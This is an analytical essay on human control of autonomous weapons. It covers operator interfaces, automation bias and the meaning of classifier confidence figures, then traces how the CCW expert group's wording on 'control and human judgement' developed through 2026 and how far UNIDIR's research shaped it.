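Human-centred design starts from what operators need to know, whereas older interfaces tended to show what engineers thought important. Studies of reconnaissance drones, for example, found that operators wanted to "fly the camera", so designers automated control of the aircraft's roll, pitch and yaw. The interface of a more autonomous system should also show its current mode and when it is near its limits, and help the operator take over. For example, a warning that switching the system to "ready" would make it fire might have prevented the F/A-18 from being shot down.

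Designers may assume that a simple interface is a clear one. The US directive on autonomous weapons requires interfaces to be "readily understandable to trained operators", but many experts on complex systems object that a tidy display only hides complexity from the user. The order to bring Patriot's launchers to ready was simple, but its effect depended on a mode set elsewhere. Showing everything doesn't solve the problem either. Crowe complained that the Vincennes's captain could not easily separate crucial data from the rest. Designers have to decide beforehand what is crucial, and their choice can be wrong in an unusual situation.

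A newer approach is to design for human-AI teams, in which people and software adjust to each other. The system might alert the operator when it needs input or is uncertain, or stop if an unfamiliar person takes over the controls. Some researchers propose monitoring the operator's workload through eye movements and other bodily signals. This approach could keep people involved, but it requires software that can detect when its own output is unreliable. Patriot displayed its false track as a missile, with nothing to prompt operators to question it. If the model also keeps learning, the operator has to keep up with changes in both the system and the battlefield.

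Dynamic task allocation gives people the riskiest and most morally serious tasks and leaves the rest to machines. The experts in UNIDIR's table-top exercises similarly wanted the strictest control at the moment of engagement. But the result of a technical task can determine a moral decision. In the Tornado case, the seemingly routine classification of a radar blip as a missile determined almost everything that followed.

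Training can teach operators where a system fails and when to doubt it. Puscas quotes Hawley's warning that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated. After 2003 the Army taught Patriot crews to question the system's classifications, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that it had not substantially lengthened their training. He was more pessimistic than Puscas, because he was no longer sure what adequate training meant for supervising such systems and said it was unreasonable in many respects to expect people to supervise them reliably.

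Endsley told Puscas that operators stay alert when they have meaningful tasks. Giving them such tasks seems the most promising remedy because it deals with boredom directly, while the others are mostly meant to compensate for it. But it fits poorly with missile defence, where the work has to happen faster than people can follow. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, nonetheless recommended more operator oversight and control for Patriot.

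### What does "87%" mean?

One proposal for making AI easier to trust is to show its confidence level. Puscas imagines a display that gives an 87% probability that something is a legitimate target, and asks whether that probability is high enough to attack and what the other 13% means.

If the system is well calibrated, about 87 of every 100 objects it marks "87%" are legitimate targets. An operator who attacked all 100 would strike about 13 that were not. The law sets no percentage at which such an attack becomes acceptable. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but doesn't specify how much doubt triggers this rule.

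Calibration also depends on where the developers tested the system. Suppose they used a range where half the vehicles were targets. A reading of 87% then reflects evidence about 6.7 times as likely to come from a target as from anything else (0.87 divided by 0.13). In a town where one vehicle in ten is a target, the odds start at 1 to 9. The same evidence raises them to about 6.7 to 9, a probability of 43%. The screen will still show 87% unless someone has corrected for the difference.

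The imbalance can be far greater. The Defense Science Board counted some 41,000 coalition flights in Iraq in 2003 and nine engagements of enemy missiles, a ratio of more than 4,000 to 1. At that ratio, the same evidence that gave a probability of 87% would give one below 0.2%. Even a very accurate classifier will produce many false alarms when nearly everything it classifies is friendly.

The number also doesn't show whether a misidentified target is a decoy or a school bus, how many civilians are nearby, or whether the crew is trying to surrender. It doesn't show whether the scene resembles the training data, either. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) warns that AI-powered weapons may misclassify targets under unfamiliar conditions, and a system can be wrong in such cases while reporting high confidence. The wording may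 matter too, because "87% certain" and "13% uncertain" are the same estimate but may feel different to someone about to fire. Matthew Johnson, another of the experts Puscas interviewed, dismissed such figures as "AI that mimics a relationship with the human via numbers".

Puscas cites studies in which information about a system's uncertainty improved people's performance, including when they had to take over. A number expressing that uncertainty can help an operator decide which targets to check first, but using it as permission to attack is dangerous.

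Explanations are supposed to give the operator information that the number leaves out. One common method, LIME, slightly alters the input and records how the output changes, then lists how much each feature contributed. It might show that the classifier relied mainly on a vehicle's length, which would be a useful warning if a pipe lorry were nearby. But LIME is sometimes unreliable, and Puscas notes that explanations can lead people to accept a result they should have checked. Explanations can also overwhelm an operator with detail, and a Patriot crew with a minute or less would have had little time to read one.

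Puscas takes the point about workload from Arthur Holland Michel's *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), an earlier UNIDIR study of predictability and understandability in military AI. UNIDIR's *Mystery Machines* (2020), which announced the study, reported that it was still unclear what the two terms meant and how anyone could measure or enforce suitable thresholds. An operator may learn from long experience to predict what a classifier will do without understanding how it works, and an engineer who understands its design may still fail to predict its response to a new image. Wood (2024) argues that explanations mainly help engineers, and that soldiers need above all to be able to predict what the system will do. This argument is persuasive for decisions that take seconds, but weaker for strikes planned over days, when staff have time to ask why the software chose a target.

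Language models make checking even harder. As *From Reliability to Fit* points out, people can in principle verify whether a classifier has correctly identified a vehicle and retrain it if it hasn't. They have no such simple test for an AI-written intelligence assessment or operational plan.

### Control in name only

Ingvild Bode (2026), a professor at the University of Southern Denmark, described "nominal" human control in a talk at a UN meeting in Geneva in June 2026. Under nominal control, people appear to perform legal and ethical functions but lack the time, information or mental capacity to do so. Her main example was software that recommends targets for a person to approve. The person has the final say but may rely on the software too heavily to catch its mistakes. Bode therefore wants policy to protect human agency, which she defines as the intentional capacity to take actions and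 affect outcomes.

Bode proposed that operators should be able to check AI outputs against other sources, challenge them and send what they learn back to people involved earlier in the system's life. She also proposed that organisations keep consistent records that carry concerns and known risks along the chain of command. Such records address the kind of failure reported at Minab, where an analyst's note never reached the main database. Both practices take time, so they suit planned strikes better than missile defence. Bode acknowledged that they also depend on an organisation that welcomes criticism.

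A more basic objection is that the term "control" is misleading for systems that increasingly take on decision-making roles, a view Puscas attributes to Schwarz (2021) in a footnote. On this view, the GGE treats AI as a tool over which its users keep full agency, even though the system shapes what they notice and which options they consider. Puscas raises a related question about human-AI "teaming" but does not really answer the objection.

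The Vincennes case gives the objection some support, because the ship's system left identification to people but still affected what they could see and when. But the objection is a stronger argument against assuming that operators have control than against requiring it. If a system narrows the operator's choices, the designers and commanders who adopted it bear more responsibility. Dropping the language of tools altogether would make it easier for them to blame the machine, which nobody can hold accountable.

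## How far did this work shape the terms that States negotiate?

The GGE was negotiating text on human control while UNIDIR was studying it. The two used many of the same terms, so the dates on which those terms appeared are the first evidence of influence.

### From "interaction" to "judgement and control"

The GGE's agenda for 2018 included "the human element in the use of lethal force", two years before UNIDIR used the phrase in a title. The Group's report that year listed points at which people deal with a weapon, from political direction before development to assessment after use. In 2019 the Group completed its eleven Guiding Principles. Under Principle (c), human-machine interaction may take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life cycle, and it should ensure that the weapon's use complies with international law. The amount of interaction needed depends on factors such as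 the operational context and the characteristics of the whole system. The term "interaction" is weak because it also covers pressing a button whenever a light comes on.

The Group failed to agree on substantive conclusions in 2021. In 2023 it agreed that States should, when necessary, limit the types of target a weapon can engage and the duration, area and scale of its operation.

The formula about judgement and control came with the rolling text, a draft of elements for a possible instrument that the Chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced in 2024. According to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he described the text as a synthesis of States' proposals and earlier work, so it is hard to credit the formula to any one delegation. A July 2024 version referred to "context-appropriate human involvement and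 judgement". Article 36 (2024) supported that passage because the passage also covered weapons whose operators give only nominal input. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* reports that by 8 November "control" had replaced "involvement", and that the draft prohibited the use of weapons that operate without such control and judgement.

Article 36 (2025) called the link between lawful use and human control central to the whole text. The United Kingdom was less supportive and suggested "involvement". According to a United Nations transcript, another delegation also preferred that word before accepting "control". Varella (2025), in *Disarmament is Always the Smartest Choice*, praised the quality of the March 2025 discussion on human control. By May the Chair had written a background paper that put judgement first. Human Rights Watch (2025) treated the new phrase as related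 to meaningful human control.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, treats "context-appropriate human judgement and control" as necessary for the use and effects of these weapons to comply with international law. To provide it, States should ensure that a person in a responsible chain of command assesses the legal obligations, and that those responsible limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements that the weapon can undertake by itself. The weapon should not be able to significantly change its own mission parameters, and it should either disable itself or allow people to deactivate it in time. It should operate within a defined perimeter, and its targets should be military objects. The draft also calls for understandable interfaces, training, and measures against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

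By then the draft no longer contained the prohibition. Human Rights Watch objected in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) that the draft obliged States to preserve human control without making clear that weapons lacking it should be banned. Acheson reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (2026) that the Chair had also moved the formula from the section on existing law to the one on duties specific to these weapons. This made it harder to present the formula as a restatement of rules that already bind everyone.

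### What "judgement" adds

Judgement is the assessment that the law requires people to make, for instance whether the expected civilian harm is excessive. Control is the ability to keep the weapon within the limits of that assessment. Either can exist without the other. Suppose a commander sends a munition into a town to find a rocket launcher, confines it to two streets for ten minutes and can call it back, but never asks who lives there. The commander has control but has not exercised judgement. Now suppose the staff study the streets, conclude that a strike at three in the morning would be lawful, and release a munition that will search until noon and cannot be recalled. They have exercised judgement, but only about the first part of what the munition may do.

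At the GGE's last session, which opened on 31 August 2026, the Chair tried a different word order, "control and human judgment", so that "human" described only "judgment". The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) includes an automatic transcript of the debate. Israel welcomed the change because the old phrase could suggest continuous human control over a weapon in operation. In Israel's view, people may exercise judgement through a system's design, its operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate it. The United Kingdom argued that some mechanisms of control need not be human, but that the judgement that applies the law must be. Pakistan replied that "control" without "human" could be read to mean that a machine could control itself.

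The more important dispute was over when people must exercise control. Under the Chair's draft, they could do so "directly or indirectly", provided they determined from the anticipated effects that using the weapon would be lawful. Norway read this to mean that one determination before activation would be enough. Pakistan warned that a State could then meet the requirement by making that determination in good faith, regardless of how well it could constrain the weapon afterwards. Ireland proposed that people must also remain able to act on their judgement throughout the operation. Singapore called this impossible for air defence, where threats arrive within seconds.

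Norway answered that its version of Ireland's idea did not require constant control, only that people be able to apply a judgement to the weapon at the moment the law requires that judgement. This is convincing for the munition in the town. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective, and a commander who has lost contact with the munition cannot do that. Singapore's example is different because there may be no time for a second judgement, so people have to do nearly all of the judging beforehand.

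### What "context" leaves open

Two UNIDIR studies from 2025 help explain why States find it so hard to write a common rule. For one, Netta Goussac and Magdalena Pacholska reviewed the legal literature, and for the other, Yasmin Afina held regional consultations. Summarising the results in *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS*, Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina write that many disagreements about autonomous weapons are old disagreements about IHL that the new technology amplifies. States may not be ready for a single interpretation, but they are interested in practical measures to improve compliance.

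Turkey's statement on the last day of the GGE fits the first finding well. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, said that each "must" in the GGE's text applied to a State only to the extent of that State's own obligations. This disagreement is about treaties and customary law, and it would exist even if nobody had built an autonomous weapon.

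The studies also found that scenario exercises are an effective way to continue. UNIDIR runs such exercises, so it has an interest in that finding. It acted on the finding by producing the compendium, published in June 2026, which contains 43 scenarios. Of these, 29 are set in wars between States and 14 in non-international armed conflicts, such as a government's war against an armed group. The scenarios cover land, sea and air, and all follow one template. Each operational variable has three variants, so a group can change a condition and see whether its answer changes.

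In the compendium, Persi Paoli and his co-authors leave legal interpretation to States, and they add that including a use of these weapons in a scenario does not mean endorsing it. Governments that disagree about the law can therefore accept the scenarios, but they can also work through the same one without changing their views.

Two of the scenarios show how much depends on the setting. LAND-101 concerns targeting in a city, and AIR-302 concerns drones that threaten an airbase. The details and conclusions that follow are illustrative and do not come from UNIDIR.

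Suppose the weapon is looking for an enemy command vehicle in the city. Civilians walk past, ambulances use the same road, and the vehicle may stop outside a clinic. A sensible commander would specify a narrow type of target, limit the weapon to a few minutes of searching and a single engagement, and keep a link through which a person can call off the attack. If the link fails, the weapon should abort the attack. There is usually time for a person to look again, and a missed vehicle can be attacked later.

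If thirty drones arrived at the airbase within a minute, a limit of one engagement would make the defence useless, and requiring a person to approve each shot would delay the guns. People can still set the guns to fire only inside a certain zone, only after a warning, and only at objects of a certain size and speed. They can also keep friendly aircraft out of the zone and switch the system off when the raid ends. But if the base shares a runway with a civilian airport, these measures may not be enough, and the commander may have to accept a slower defence.

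Guns designed to shoot down uncrewed drones could still count as lethal autonomous weapons. On the last day of the GGE, the Chair recorded that the Group's characterisation depends on what a system can do, not on the purpose of its design, and a gun that can destroy a drone may also be able to destroy a crewed helicopter.

These cases support the usual defence of "context-appropriate" control, that no fixed level suits every weapon. A rule strict enough for the city would disable the airbase's guns. The critics worry about who decides what a context requires. At the preparatory meeting for the Review Conference, Russia described human control as important but said that States should decide its forms and methods for themselves. If States don't have to explain their choices, each can call whatever its armed forces already do "appropriate".

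The ICRC proposed a middle position. It pointed out that the measures in the GGE's draft set no maximum area or duration, so they already left room for context, and it argued that States should therefore have to apply all of them. The defenders of the airbase could then allow more engagements than the commander in the city, but both would have to set a limit. Canada and Israel rejected this. Canada did not regard the measures as cumulative obligations, and Israel wanted the text to list what control "can include, where appropriate". The variety of weapons is a poor reason to make the measures optional, because leaving the amounts open already allows for it.

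### The wording that survived

The GGE adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, in a meeting that ran into the early hours of the next day. The Chair summarised the central element as a requirement of control and human judgement to ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict". The formula had begun with "context-appropriate" until that week, when the drafts moved the factors that make up the context into a separate paragraph.

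Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) welcomed the affirmation of human control and judgement but called the report "significantly watered down". The final version omits design and development, ethical considerations, and the references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the States that insisted on changes, and states that the text now covers only IHL. The Chair's phrase may be slightly wider, because Norway had understood similar wording to include human rights law where it applies in armed conflict.

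Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that "control and human judgment" created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control. The new characterisation of lethal autonomous weapon systems covers weapons and components "operating together". EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) argues that this could include a network in which different sensors and software identify the target each time. It may then be unclear in advance whose judgement and control the rule is about.

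The next decision was up to the CCW Review Conference in November. In August the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 parties to the convention ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text. By the end of the GGE's session there were 70, about 55% of the 128 parties, but the consensus rule required more than a majority.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, gives a critical account of the conference's last night. A proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had majority support early in the week, but by two in the morning on 21 November it had been weakened to a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three the first had become "elaborate" and the second had been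 removed. The GGE will continue drafting until 2028, and the conference left it to the Group to recommend whether the result should be legally binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

### UNIDIR's share

UNIDIR's 2020 iceberg model cannot be the source of Principle (c), which is a year older. The GGE's 2018 list of the points at which people interact with a weapon may well have influenced the model. Other similarities between UNIDIR's work and the December 2025 text have several possible sources.

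| Idea in the December 2025 text | Earlier UNIDIR work | Other earlier sources |
|---|---|---|
| Human role across the life cycle | Model of decisions (2020) and later papers | GGE report (2018), Principle (c) (2019) |
| Limits on target, duration and area | Eight parameters (2014) | Article 36; SIPRI and the ICRC (2020); GGE report (2023); for duration, the US directive (2012) |
| Understandable interfaces | Interface report (2022) | US directive (2012) |
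| Measures against automation bias | Interface report (2022) | The human-factors research it drew on |

The strongest alternative source for the limits is a 2020 report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC. It grouped measures of control into limits on the weapon's use, such as its targets and operating time, limits on the environment, such as keeping civilians away, and arrangements for people to supervise the weapon and intervene. The December text contains versions of all of these. The ICRC also takes part in the GGE and proposes wording there, which is a much more direct way to influence a text than publishing a study. In September, it asked delegates to restore the limit on the number of engagements and a restriction to targets that are military by nature. However, the ICRC's ideas are hard to separate from UNIDIR's, because Goussac helped write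 the 2020 report before she co-wrote one of UNIDIR's 2025 studies.

Shared vocabulary is also weak evidence of influence. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists a working paper on the "human element" that eleven European States submitted in 2025. UNIDIR used that phrase in a title in 2020, but it had been on the GGE's agenda since 2018. A citation of UNIDIR alongside a specific proposal would be better evidence. When Pakistan and Japan argued in September that judgement comes before control, they credited the African Group.

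UNIDIR had access to the people who negotiate. Governments nominated some of the experts in its exercises, and nine governments supported the compendium, including five of the eleven that wrote the European paper. One of the five was the Netherlands, whose ambassador chaired the GGE. This access makes influence plausible, particularly on officials new to the subject, but it doesn't show that any of them changed a position. The clearest documented borrowing was by UNIDIR, whose compendium took its description of autonomous weapons from the GGE's December draft.

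UNIDIR probably helped spread the idea that people exercise control at many points before a weapon fires. Delegations with opposing aims now rely on it. Norway used it to explain why human control need not be constant, and Israel used it to argue that the law does not require a human determination for each use. If UNIDIR's research did spread the idea, it gave both sides an argument but did not settle their disagreement.

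The compendium's influence on the terms could be easier to trace. The GGE has two more years of drafting, and a delegation that wants a limit on engagements to be mandatory could use LAND-101 to show what happens without one.
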